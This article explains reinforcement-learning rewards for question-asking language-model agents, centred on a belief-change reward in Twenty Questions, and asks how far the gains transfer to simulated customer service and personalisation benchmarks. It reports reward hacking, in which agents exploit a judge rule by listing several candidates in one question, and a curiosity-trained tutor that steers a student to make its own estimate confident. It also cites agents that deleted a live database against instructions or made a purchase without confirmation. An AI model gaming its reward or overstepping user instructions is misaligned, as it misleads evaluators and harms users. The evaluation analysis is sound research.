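# Testing whether agents trained with one reward signal generalise to simulated customer service and personalisation

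## What is being tested and why simulation is used

Language models increasingly work as agents that ask questions, give answers or call software tools over several turns to reach a goal. Developers often improve these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Much of this training uses one narrow setting and one way of computing the score. To find out whether the skill carries over, some researchers test the trained agent, without further training, on simulated versions of real jobs, such as customer service and personalisation, which means fitting advice to one person's circumstances.

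In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a word and the other has 20 yes-or-no questions to find it. An agent trained to win this game might also do better as a support representative who has to find out why a customer's car vibrates when it idles, because both tasks require narrowing the possibilities with each question and keeping track of the answers. But the game's secret words are common English nouns, its answers are "yes" and "no", and winning doesn't require knowing what an engine mount does, so the training may not help.

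Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, ran this experiment with two small models, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained on a game because, they argue, ordinary training text is poor at teaching models to ask useful questions. The web has many questions with answers, but it seldom records what the asker already knew, and a question that is useful to one person may give another no new information.

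### Episodes, turns and rewards

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. It starts with a prompt that describes the task. In each turn, the agent takes one action and receives a reply. The episode ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of turns (20 in the game). The agent bases each action on the whole conversation so far.

The reward signal is a number computed from what the agent did. Training searches for the model settings θ that maximise J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average reward R over the episodes τ that the model produces with those settings. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to sample episodes and then shift θ so that the actions in high-reward episodes become more probable.

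The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the whole episode succeeded. In Twenty Questions, the agent earns it only by naming the secret word within the limit.

A common method for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent plays four games with the same secret word, winning one and losing three, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, which is about 0.43. The win comes out at +1.73 and each loss at −0.58. Training then makes the agent's questions in the winning game more likely and those in the losing games less likely. If all four games end the same way, every reward equals the average, so every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that word.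 *RePO* (2025) and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) propose fixes for this problem. Auzina and colleagues used 16 games per word and chose training words of medium difficulty.

Standard GRPO also assigns a single number to the whole attempt, as *FIPO* (2026) notes. If the agent asks an excellent question at turn 4, repeats itself at turns 9, 10 and 11, and guesses the word by luck at turn 19, all of those questions become more probable. The wasted ones should eventually become less probable, because they appear in losses as well as wins, but that takes many games.

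Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as conversations get longer. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up it cites, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A single reward for the whole episode can penalise a wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct actions after it equally.

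The alternative is to reward each turn, but it is hard to judge a turn before the conversation has ended. A support conversation has no equivalent of the tests that a coding agent can run as it works. Developers can train a second model to estimate how likely the conversation is to succeed from each point, but Auzina and colleagues consider this often too expensive with large language models. Human labels for individual steps also cost money, and an agent may learn to exploit a scoring model built from them. Auzina and colleagues instead use a belief-change reward, which credits a turn when it raises the probability that the agent assigns to the correct answer. They add this turn-level feedback to the outcome reward, as does *TRACE* (2026), another method for long tasks.

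None of these schemes directly measures what a turn contributed. Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, and warns against equating the information a turn yields with its causal effect on the outcome. The distinction matters in customer service because a question can tell the agent a good deal about a fault without helping a customer who has already hung up.

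### Three distances from the training task

Results described as "generalisation" vary widely in strength, depending on how different the test is from the training. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the customer-service test that Auzina and colleagues later used, distinguishes between tasks and groups of tasks. For example, guessing the word "apple" is a task in the group Twenty Questions.

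The shortest distance is from the training items to new items of the same task. Auzina and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 secret words and tested it on words that were not in the training set. Gains at this distance can be large. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score on the harder ones rose by 60 points.

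New tasks with a similar form are further from the training task. In Guess My City, the agent must identify one of 185 cities, but it can ask open questions and gets full sentences in reply. In Murder Mystery, it plays a detective who examines evidence and questions witnesses before making an accusation. The agent still has to find a hidden answer, but it needs different moves to do so.

Gains can shrink sharply when the setting changes. Xi and colleagues also moved agents between five environments that differed in background knowledge and available commands. A 3-billion-parameter model trained in WebShop improved by 73 points there and by about 6 points on average in the other four. A larger model trained in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, scored about 3 points lower in the other environments than it had before training.

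The tests furthest from training in the guessing-game study are simulated jobs. In one, the agent diagnoses 200 customer problems, each starting with a vague complaint. In another, it advises 1,000 invented people, who open with requests as vague as asking for a good dinner recipe. The agent can ask each person only three questions about their preferences before giving advice.

Calling the customer-service test a "job" can make it seem further from Twenty Questions than it is. Both have a hidden solution, allow one question per turn, and end after 20 turns or as soon as the agent finds the answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a much more demanding customer-service test. The agent must use software tools to look up orders or flight bookings, follow written company rules, and leave the shop's or airline's database in the correct state. An agent could be good at diagnosing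 problems without having any of these skills.

The distance between training and test also depends on the training tasks. Tajwar and colleagues included 628 customer-service problems in their training collection, so the 200 test problems are new examples of a familiar task for an agent trained on those problems, but a new task for one trained only on Twenty Questions. A transfer score therefore means little without a list of the agent's training tasks.

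### Why developers start with simulated customers

In all of these tests, the simulated user is a language model instructed to play the customer or the person being helped. A judge, which may be a program or another language model, decides whether the agent succeeded, or how well.

Agents can do serious harm when they make mistakes with real customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's web agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Reinforcement learning increases the risk because agents learn by trial and error and make many mistakes early in training. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) therefore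 argues against training agents on live user accounts, where they might move someone's money or do something else that can't be undone. Training on live accounts also raises privacy concerns.

Simulation is also used because training requires so many conversations. One pass through 1,000 secret words, with 16 games each, takes 16,000 conversations and up to 320,000 questions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a retail agent with human participants, allowing 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that pace, the 16,000 games would take people well over 2,000 hours, and the developers would need those hours again for every variant of the reward they tried.

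Records of past conversations are not an adequate substitute for simulation. Tajwar and colleagues observe that most naturally occurring data lacks the structure and context needed to model an interaction. A transcript is also fixed, so it contains no reply if the agent asks something the original representative never asked. A simulated customer can make up a reply that fits its instructions.

Simulation also makes tests repeatable. A real customer whose problem has been solved does not bring the same problem to a second agent. Yao and colleagues can restart a scenario as often as they like with the same database and customer instructions, and only the wording of the conversation changes. They can therefore compare two agents fairly and see whether one agent succeeds every time or only occasionally.

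A drawback of simulation is that the simulator often also judges whether the agent succeeded. In the customer-service test of Auzina and colleagues, the model that plays the customer also decides when the agent has solved the problem, so a lenient model can pass an agent that hasn't solved it. Tajwar and colleagues found a similar problem in their own tasks, where the simulated environment sometimes marked failed episodes as successes, and they added a separate judge to filter those out. Yao and colleagues instead use a program that compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. An agent can still pass this check after breaking company rules, for example by sending back an order without first getting the customer's consent.

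### From a test score to a real customer

Suppose an agent trained on a guessing game does well with simulated customers. Concluding that it would serve real customers reliably requires three separate inferences, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

One inference is that the training caused any improvement in the simulated test. Supporting it requires a comparison with the same model before training, to check whether the training helped, and another with a model that had the same practice under a different reward, to check whether the improvement came from the reward or just the practice. Auzina and colleagues provide both, but these comparisons leave open what exactly the agent learned. The judge in their Twenty Questions ends the game as soon as a question mentions the secret word, even as an example, and the agents learned to pack examples into their questions ("such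 as, carrot, onion or potato"). That habit exploits a rule of the game. Some of it may carry over as a sensible way to offer a customer several possible causes at once, but how much can't be determined from a higher game score.

Another inference is that results with simulated users will hold for real people. An agent's score also depends on the simulated customer, and the effect can be considerable. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer, from one version of Anthropic's Sonnet to a later one, and the success rate rose from 67% to 76%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with 451 human participants and found that the simulated ones were too cooperative, which made the agent look better than it was. This inference might therefore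 fail even if the training method is excellent and transfers to the simulated job.

The last inference is from an average score to dependable service. If a shop receives ten kinds of request equally often, one agent might always resolve eight kinds and always fail at the other two, while a second resolves each kind eight times out of ten, at random. Both score 80%. The shop can send the two kinds that the first agent fails at to a human colleague and rely on the agent for the rest, but it can't tell which requests the second agent will fail. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, to show this difference. The more familiar pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, gives the second agent the higher score. Neither measure accounts for how serious a failure is. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, a success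 rate counts a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file alike as one failed task.

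## How the belief-change reward works

At any point in a game of Twenty Questions, a training program can measure how likely the agent would be to name the secret word if it had to answer immediately. The belief-change reward is based on how this probability changes after each question, so a good question can earn credit even if the agent later loses. Auzina and colleagues call the method ΔBelief-RL (Δ means change, and RL means reinforcement learning). An earlier Microsoft project on information-seeking agents also rewarded each question according to how much its answer brought the model's belief about the world closer to the truth.

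### The game and the imitation stage

Auzina and colleagues started from the 10,000 most common nouns in a large collection of English text. They used one language model to remove unsuitable words and another, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to play 32 games with each remaining word. After dropping the words that Gemini never guessed, they had 4,678. They set aside 487 for the final test and 238 for choosing settings during development, leaving 3,953 for training.

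The judge is another language model, Qwen3-14B, which is given the secret word. It replies "yes" or "no", marks the question as invalid or repeated, or declares the game finished.

Initially, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won none of its test games and the 4-billion-parameter one won about 5%. A model that never wins learns nothing from an outcome reward, so Auzina and colleagues first trained both models to imitate Gemini. They used 562 of Gemini's shortest winning games, covering 341 of the training words. This raised the success rates to about 10% and 13%. They then ran reinforcement learning on 1,000 of the other training words.

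Imitation may also have made the belief measurements more useful. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked the probability that Qwen3 models gave to the true answer during Twenty Questions. The models struggled to update their beliefs, even when the experiment controlled for question quality, but fine-tuning taught them to update coherently. If the probability of "honeycrisp" doesn't change when the model learns that the word is a kind of apple, the belief-change reward has nothing to measure.

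### Measuring the belief

After each reply, the training program adds a short prompt that asks for the secret word. It then looks up the probability that the model would answer correctly. In symbols, the belief after turn t is

b_t = p_θ(y | h_t, e),

where y is the secret word, h_t is the conversation so far, e is the added prompt and θ stands for the model's current settings. The agent never sees the secret word. Only the program knows it, and uses it to look up the right probability. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so the measurement costs little.

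The belief change is the logarithm of the ratio between the new belief and the old one:

ΔBelief_t = ln(b_t / b_{t−1}) = ln b_t − ln b_{t−1}.

Because of the logarithm, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.004 earns as much credit as a rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Subtracting the probabilities instead would give the second rise 100 times as much credit, and the early questions in a game would earn almost nothing. Suppose the agent considers 1,024 words equally likely. A question whose answer rules out half of them doubles the probability of the right one, which earns ln 2, or about 0.69. Ten such questions identify the word, and each earns the same credit.

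The credit depends on the answer the agent actually received, so a lucky question can earn more than a sensible one. Asking at turn 2 whether the word is a striped animal is usually a waste, but if the word is "zebra", the agent's belief in the correct word rises sharply. Training has to average out this luck over many games.

### The full reward

The reward for each turn is

r_t = r_outcome + λ · max(ΔBelief_t, 0) + r_penalty.

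The first term is the outcome of the game, which Auzina and colleagues multiplied by 2. The second is the belief change, clipped so that falls count as zero, then multiplied by a weight λ of 0.1. The last term contains three penalties: 0.05 for every turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The experiment's "one reward signal" combines these five parts into a single number.

As an example, suppose the agent's belief in the secret word starts at 0.001 and moves to 0.004, 0.002 and 0.02 over three questions.

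| Question | Belief before | Belief after | Belief change | After clipping | Multiplied by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | +1.39 | 1.39 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.02 | +2.30 | 2.30 | 0.230 |
| Total | | | +3.00 | 3.69 | 0.369 |

Without clipping, the changes add up to ln(0.02/0.001) = ln 20, or about 3.00. The intermediate beliefs cancel out, so any sequence of beliefs from 0.001 to 0.02 gives the same total. With clipping, the total is about 3.69, because the agent isn't penalised for the fall at question 2 but is still rewarded for reversing it at question 3.

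Training then uses a turn-level version of GRPO, which scores each question separately, so the third question in a game can get a higher score than the second. The model can also learn when it loses all 16 games with the same word, because the belief changes will usually differ between those games.

### Why clipping breaks a known guarantee

Giving an agent extra rewards is risky because it may learn to collect them instead of doing the task. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, uses a function φ that gives every situation a number called its potential. The extra reward for a step is γφ(next situation) − φ(current situation), where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that leaves a situation and comes back to it gains nothing overall, and the extra reward doesn't change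 which behaviour is best. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later extension of this result in which the potential depends on the agent's beliefs.

The unclipped belief change has this form, with φ equal to ln b and γ equal to 1. But the guarantee doesn't apply to the reward that Auzina and colleagues used, most obviously because that reward is clipped. If the belief falls from 0.004 to 0.002 and returns to 0.004, the agent earns 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, for ending up where it started. The penalties for those two turns total 0.10, so the agent still loses overall. But if the belief falls to less than about 37% of its earlier value and recovers within two turns, the credit exceeds the penalties. There is no sign that the agents learned to do this. During training, they cut both the number of questions per game and the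 share of repeated questions faster than agents trained without the belief-change term.

If an agent reasoned perfectly and the judge always answered truthfully, the agent's belief in the secret word would never fall, because each answer could only rule out other words. A fall therefore means that the model misread a clue or the judge made a mistake. The judge did make mistakes in this experiment. In two sample games with the word "honeycrisp", it told one agent that the word was a red apple and told the other that it wasn't. With clipping, the agent isn't penalised for these falls. Real customers also misremember and contradict themselves, so falls would probably be common in service conversations too.

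The guarantee would have other problems even without clipping. It assumes that the potential left over at the end makes no difference, which is true if the conversation goes on forever and later rewards count for less and less, but a game of Twenty Questions stops after at most 20 turns. An agent that loses with a belief of 0.3 therefore collects more reward than one that loses with a belief of 0.01, although the original task treats both as failures. This helps the agent learn by giving it credit for getting close, but it changes what the agent is trained to do.

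The potential also comes from the model being trained, so the measure changes as the model changes. Turn-level GRPO then rescales the rewards by comparing games with one another, so training no longer maximises the simple sum in the proof. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the belief-change reward leads to good questions.

### Testing the measurement and the settings

Auzina and colleagues first took games played by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and measured how the small Qwen3 models' beliefs changed over each conversation. On average, the belief in the secret word rose steadily, and it rose faster in the games that DeepSeek won. This is only a correlation, because an easy word could produce both a fast rise and a win.

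They then intervened in the games. At each turn, the agent proposed eight questions, the program simulated the judge's reply to each, and the game continued with the question that raised the belief most. The success rate rose significantly for both model sizes without further training, which is better evidence that choosing questions by belief change helps to win games. But some of the improvement may arise simply because the agent in effect gets eight chances per turn to hit on the secret word, since a question that mentions the word probably also produces the largest belief change. The procedure also can't be used in a real game, because the program needs to know the secret word.

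Training collapsed when the weight λ was 0.5 or higher. It was stable at 0.05, and 0.1 gave the best results on the validation words. The weight probably matters because raw belief changes can be very large. They ranged from about −22 to 24, and a change of 24 means that the probability rose more than 20-billion-fold. At a weight of 0.1, such a jump adds 2.4 to the reward, roughly as much as the outcome term. At 0.5 it adds 12, which far outweighs the reward for winning the game.

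Auzina and colleagues compared five ways of handling the belief change, and clipping it at zero worked best. The unclipped version, which is closest to the shaping theory, trained noticeably worse because large negative values could outweigh the outcome reward. Squashing all values into a narrow range also did worse because it removed useful differences between questions. Another version used an older copy of the model as a reference to stop the agent from over-optimising the reward, but it did worse too. The second-best version kept only the positive changes, as clipping does, but then rescaled them.

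The agent learned from penalties as well as from its own growing confidence. Combining all the reward terms gave the highest success rate on the training words. Of the terms added to stabilise training, the small penalty for every turn had the largest effect.

### Results in Twenty Questions

Auzina and colleagues mainly compare their agents, called CIA (Curious Information-seeking Agent), with agents trained using StarPO, which is GRPO with one score for the whole conversation. They gave the StarPO agents the same outcome reward and penalties as CIA, and tuned the StarPO agents' learning rate and another training setting separately for each model size. Each agent played eight games with every test word.

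| Agent | Average success rate | Words guessed in at least one of eight games |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, imitation only | 9.97% | 32.03% |
| 1.7B, StarPO | 16.54% | 45.73% |
| 1.7B, CIA | 24.80% | 53.10% |
| 4B, imitation only | 13.34% | 36.87% |
| 4B, StarPO | 24.36% | 59.12% |
| 4B, CIA | 33.72% or 35.65% | 63.97% or 66.05% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.83% | 27.71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (about 670B) | 14.35% | 47.34% |

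The belief-change reward added about 8 percentage points to the 1.7B agent's success rate and 9 to 11 points to the 4B agent's. The 1.7B agent trained with it did about as well as the 4B agent trained with StarPO. The advantage at 4B falls to 5 to 7 points when the agent gets eight attempts, so part of the gain comes from more consistently guessing words that the StarPO agent also guesses sometimes.

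The 4B agent has two figures because the published results are inconsistent. The project's web page, in a copy from April 2026, gives 33.72%. An appendix to the paper gives 35.65%, and the same number appears in a test with other simulated users. Auzina and colleagues have since published the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, but the abstract there contains neither number. The agent beats StarPO on either figure, but its lead is uncertain by about two points. The paper also gives two sets of sizes for its word splits, and the sizes above are from the appendix on data.

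CIA has both a belief-change term and a separate score for each turn, while StarPO has neither, so CIA's lead measures their combined effect. Comparing CIA with a StarPO agent that has turn-level scores but no belief-change term would show how much of the lead comes from the belief-change term.

The agents also succeeded more often when they had more turns than in training. Training games ended after 20 turns, but Auzina and colleagues tested the agents with up to 50. The 4B CIA agent's success rate rose by 26 points between turn 20 and turn 50, compared with 13 for StarPO. If the CIA agent had learned only a routine that fits into 20 questions, the extra turns should have helped it much less.

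### The habit of naming several candidates

Any mention of the secret word ends the game, so the agent wins even if it only asks whether the secret is related to that word. Asking two separate questions in one turn is invalid and loses the agent 5 points, but a single question can include a list of examples without penalty.

The agents' habit of listing examples helped the 4B agent win one of the "honeycrisp" games. The agent learned at question 10 that the word was an apple, a pear or an orange, but then wasted several turns on bananas, grapes, peaches and pineapples, which that answer had already ruled out. It won at question 19 by asking whether the fruit was a honeycrisp, a McIntosh or a cider apple, which would count as three guesses under the usual rules.

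Auzina and colleagues describe the habit as the best strategy for the environment they built. A plain question about a category has two possible answers and gives at most one bit of information. If the question also lists well-known members of the category, it has three. "No" rules out the category, "finished" means the game is won, and "yes" means the word is in the category but isn't one of the examples. This kind of question gives the most information, about 1.58 bits, when all three answers are equally likely.

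The habit doesn't by itself make the comparison with StarPO unfair, since both agents trained with the same judge and could learn the same trick. The comparison with the larger models is less fair, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B had no practice in this environment and the agent's instructions don't mention the rule. Some of the small agents' lead over a model more than 100 times their size may therefore reflect knowledge of how this judge works rather than better questions. According to *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, belief measurements can reveal when a model trained by reinforcement learning is exploiting its reward, so they might help researchers find such tricks.

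How much the habit can help on other tasks depends on their rules. Guess My City has an automatic check against naming several cities at once, but the customer-service test has no such check against naming several possible causes in one question.

### Other ways to reward information

The belief-change reward only works if the training program has the correct answer. Some questions have a single correct answer, such as a broken engine mount, but hundreds of recipes could satisfy someone who asks for a good dinner recipe. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that training towards one reference answer could make an agent's suggestions less varied when several answers would do. Other researchers have developed rewards that measure information differently, and some of these rewards don't need a reference answer.

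*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2026) rewards a turn if the reply changes what the agent does next. Suppose a user wants to book a flight for next week. The agent asks which airport they are leaving from, the user says Boston, and the agent searches for flights from Boston. The program calculates the log-probability of this search given the user's reply, then calculates it again with the reply replaced by "No information found". The reward is the difference between the two, averaged over the tokens of the search command. In this case it would be large, and the question about the airport would get the credit.

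This calculation needs no answer key, but it doesn't distinguish good information from bad. If a customer wrongly blames the alternator and the agent starts asking about alternators, the turn earns credit because the reply changed the agent's next action. The same turn would earn nothing under the belief-change reward, because the probability of the true cause wouldn't have risen.

InfoPO therefore combines the information reward with an outcome reward and automatically adjusts the balance between them. The information reward has the most weight when all attempts at a task have the same outcome, and its weight falls as the outcomes become more varied. Identical outcomes are common early in training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Kong and colleagues found them in 31% to 38% of groups of attempts on two benchmarks and in 76% on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can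 also change the shared system.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, InfoPO averaged 0.455 across 13 scores from three benchmarks, compared with 0.410 for the best competing training method. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.481 against 0.416. These averages aren't success rates, because one of the scores can exceed 1. The improvement on the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench was much smaller. With the larger model, InfoPO's success rates on these tasks were between 16% and 19%, about one percentage point above the best competitor.

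The outcome reward was essential. When Kong and colleagues removed it and trained only with the information reward, the averages dropped to 0.312 and 0.319. The second average, for the 4-billion-parameter model, is slightly lower than that model's average before any training, so the information reward alone didn't help it.

The researchers also checked whether the agents were asking vague questions to get long replies. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were targeted questions about something the task required and 12% were generic open questions. Generic questions became much more common when they switched off the automatic balancing.

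To support the method, Kong and colleagues prove that an agent must gather a minimum amount of information to succeed. For example, to identify one of 16 equally likely intentions with certainty, the information it gathers must total at least ln 16, or about 2.77. The proof compares the user's actual reply with an average over all the replies the user might have given, whereas the training program compares it with a fixed placeholder, so the result applies to an idealised version of the reward. Meeting the minimum also doesn't guarantee success, since an agent can find out which flight the user wants and still book the wrong one.

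The curiosity reward of Wan and colleagues is closer to the belief-change reward, but the hidden answer is a fact about the user. In their main experiment, an agent teaches a topic to a simulated student who prefers one of two learning styles. After each turn, a separate language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each style. The agent receives a reward when the probability of the correct style rises. One version uses the same log-ratio as Auzina and colleagues, without clipping.

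The separate model doesn't change during training, so the measure doesn't shift along with the agent. Wan and colleagues also tried a reward that departs from the shaping formula, giving the agent credit at every turn for how accurate the current estimate was instead of how much it had improved. Agents trained this way dragged out their conversations, because each extra turn with a correct estimate earned more reward.

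A language model compared pairs of conversations. It judged the agent trained on the log-ratio better than an agent without the curiosity reward in 74% of pairs for personalisation and 57.5% for general conversation quality. An agent trained on the simple difference in probability did about equally well on personalisation, at 75%, but won only 40% of the comparisons on quality, so learning more about the student didn't always improve the lesson.

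Another version rewarded the agent for making the estimate more certain, whether or not it was correct. Some agents then pushed the student towards one style. In a sample conversation, the student asked for stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. The agent could make the separate model confident by steering the conversation, without learning what the student wanted. A reward tied to the true answer doesn't have this weakness, which is an argument for using an answer key where one exists.

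All of these methods rely on a model whose beliefs follow the evidence reasonably well. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' beliefs often drift away from the true state of the problem, after which their actions become repetitive or uninformative. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called ReBel. Before each action, the agent writes down what it believes about its surroundings, using a fixed set of true-or-false statements. The program compares these with what the agent observes next. If four statements can be checked and three are right, the reward for that step is 0.75. The program holds statements it can't check yet until evidence arrives.

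If an agent believes a key is in a box, then opens the box and finds it empty, it loses credit for that belief. The program can score this without being given the key's location. But this reward measures accuracy, not progress, so in principle an agent could score well by staying where it already knows everything. ReBel also keeps the outcome reward, which encourages the agent to move on.

Tang and colleagues tested ReBel with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, ReBel succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 72.8% for standard GRPO. In WebShop, the rates were 75.1% and 56.8%. These comparisons slightly favour ReBel, because it had an extra round of training on examples of written beliefs before reinforcement learning.

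Most of the improvement came from having the agent write down its beliefs and from scoring individual steps, rather than from the belief reward. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, Tang and colleagues gave the GRPO agent the same additional training and then added the parts of ReBel one at a time. The success rate rose from 60.9% to 78.1% when the agent had to write down its beliefs. It reached 93.0% when training also scored individual steps by comparing them with steps from other attempts where the agent had written the same beliefs. Adding the belief reward raised it to 96.9%. That last gain of 3.9 points is close to the standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs in the main ALFWorld result.

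## What customer-service tests measure

Simulated customer-service tests come in two main kinds. In a diagnosis conversation, like the one in the guessing-game study, the agent only has to find the cause of a complaint, which is a small part of a support representative's work. In a transaction test, like τ-bench, it also has to work with records, company rules and a database.

### A diagnosis conversation

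Tajwar and colleagues designed the test that Auzina and colleagues later used. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the scenarios, which range from faulty electronic devices to car maintenance. Each scenario pairs a complaint with a hidden solution. In one, a refrigerator beeps continuously and doesn't cool properly because its door is slightly ajar.

The agent starts with only the complaint. It is instructed to ask targeted questions or suggest simple checks, use plain language and solve the problem quickly. The model that plays the customer is given the solution, but is instructed not to reveal it and to answer like someone with little technical knowledge. When the agent suggests a remedy, this model simulates the result and reports it. It replies "Goal reached" once the agent has found the solution.

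Auzina and colleagues kept the 200 test scenarios but used a larger model, Qwen3-235B, instead of GPT-4o-mini to play the customer. They also limited the agent to one question per turn, on the grounds that several questions at once would confuse a real customer.

The simulated customer is instructed to end the conversation if the agent proposes the correct solution or guesses the underlying problem, so the agent can succeed without repairing anything. In a sample conversation about a car that vibrates at idle, the hidden solution is to replace a worn engine mount. The agent trained with the belief-change reward succeeds at turn 10 by asking whether the engine mount or engine block is damaged or worn out. It never explains what an engine mount is or tells the customer to replace it.

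The one-question rule is also not strictly enforced. In the same conversation, the agent asks in one turn whether the oil is low or dirty and whether the customer has changed it recently. In another, it asks about the spark plugs and about error codes. The simulated customer answers both parts each time, so an agent can ask more than 20 questions in the 20 turns allowed.

Another weakness is that the simulated customer knows the answer. When the agent asks about the transmission, the customer says it doesn't think the transmission is the cause. A real driver who had no idea why the car was shaking couldn't rule that out. Each denial eliminates a possible cause, so an agent can make progress by naming one part after another, as in Twenty Questions. The agent trained only by imitation does this in its sample conversation, asking about the spark plug wires, air filter, fuel filter, alternator,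 transmission fluid and suspension before reaching the engine mounts at turn 16. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) says that many simulated users become "unwitting oracles" by inadvertently revealing outcomes to the agent.

The simulated customer is given only the complaint and the solution, and must invent everything else. In a third conversation about the same fault, the StarPO agent asks what make the car is. The customer confirms that it is a Honda, then calls it a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again, then a Toyota Camry. The agent spends almost all its remaining turns on the question and fails. It was a poor question, since the make had little to do with the vibration, but if the customer had been consistent, the agent could have settled it in a few turns and moved on.

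### Parts of the job that the diagnosis test leaves out

In this test, the agent has no tools, so it can't look up a warranty, book a repair or issue a refund. It also has no records to check what the customer says, has no written company rules to follow, and doesn't need to confirm who the customer is. A real representative might have to find out whether the company pays for a new engine mount, but the simulated conversation ends before that question comes up.

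The test contains no requests that the agent should refuse, because every scenario has a solution it should offer. The agent also cannot hand a difficult case to a colleague. If the customer mentions a particular product, the agent is instructed to act as a representative of the product's company and not to refer the customer elsewhere.

An agent that wrongly recommends an expensive repair loses only one turn, the same as if it had asked a pointless question. The agent's instructions mention plain language and customer satisfaction, but the score depends only on whether the agent found the solution in time.

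Most of these omissions suit the original purpose. Tajwar and colleagues wanted to measure efficient, directed exploration, and tools or refund rules would have made it harder to see whether a model asks good questions. The omissions are a problem only if readers take the score as a measure of customer service as a whole.

### One retail request from start to finish

τ-bench, the test by Yao and colleagues, includes many of the missing parts. Its retail section simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and has 115 tasks. The agent has 15 tools. Seven of them change the database, for example by cancelling an order or changing an address. The others look up information, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human colleague. The company rules are in the agent's instructions.

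In one task, a language model plays a customer called Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent doesn't see these instructions, so it has to learn all this from what she says.

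To succeed, the agent must open the order after finding her account, which it can do from her name and zip code. The company's rules allow a customer to return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent can't do both. It looks up the prices of the other beds and chairs and works out that the exchange would save her $41.64, while returning the bottle would save $54.04. It gives her both figures and she chooses the return. After she confirms, the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card. The simulated customer then ends the conversation.

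A program computes the score by multiplying two numbers, each of which is 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output.

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, in which the shop has registered the return of the bottle and nothing else has changed. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that refunds the wrong card fails the task, and so does one that handles the return correctly but doesn't mention the $41.64.

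With this method, the agent can look things up in any order and phrase its answers as it likes, and nobody has to judge whether it was helpful. But the method works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If a customer's instructions didn't say which card to use, two equally good agents could end up with different databases and one of them would fail. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each customer's instructions, ran an agent on the task, removed any ambiguity they found and tried again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those that the agent rarely or never solved.

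The check on the agent's messages is cruder. It looks for the two amounts as pieces of text, so an agent that swapped them and told Mei Davis that the exchange would save her more would still pass this check. If she then chose the exchange, the database check would catch the mistake, but no check would catch it in a task where the customer only wanted information.

### How much the company rules matter

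Yao and colleagues removed the written rules from the agent's instructions to test how much it relied on them. The success rate of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on tasks for a simulated airline. The retail rules are close to common sense, whereas the airline's baggage rules, for example, depend on the passenger's membership level and cabin. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow unfamiliar written rules, and a good airline score is better evidence.

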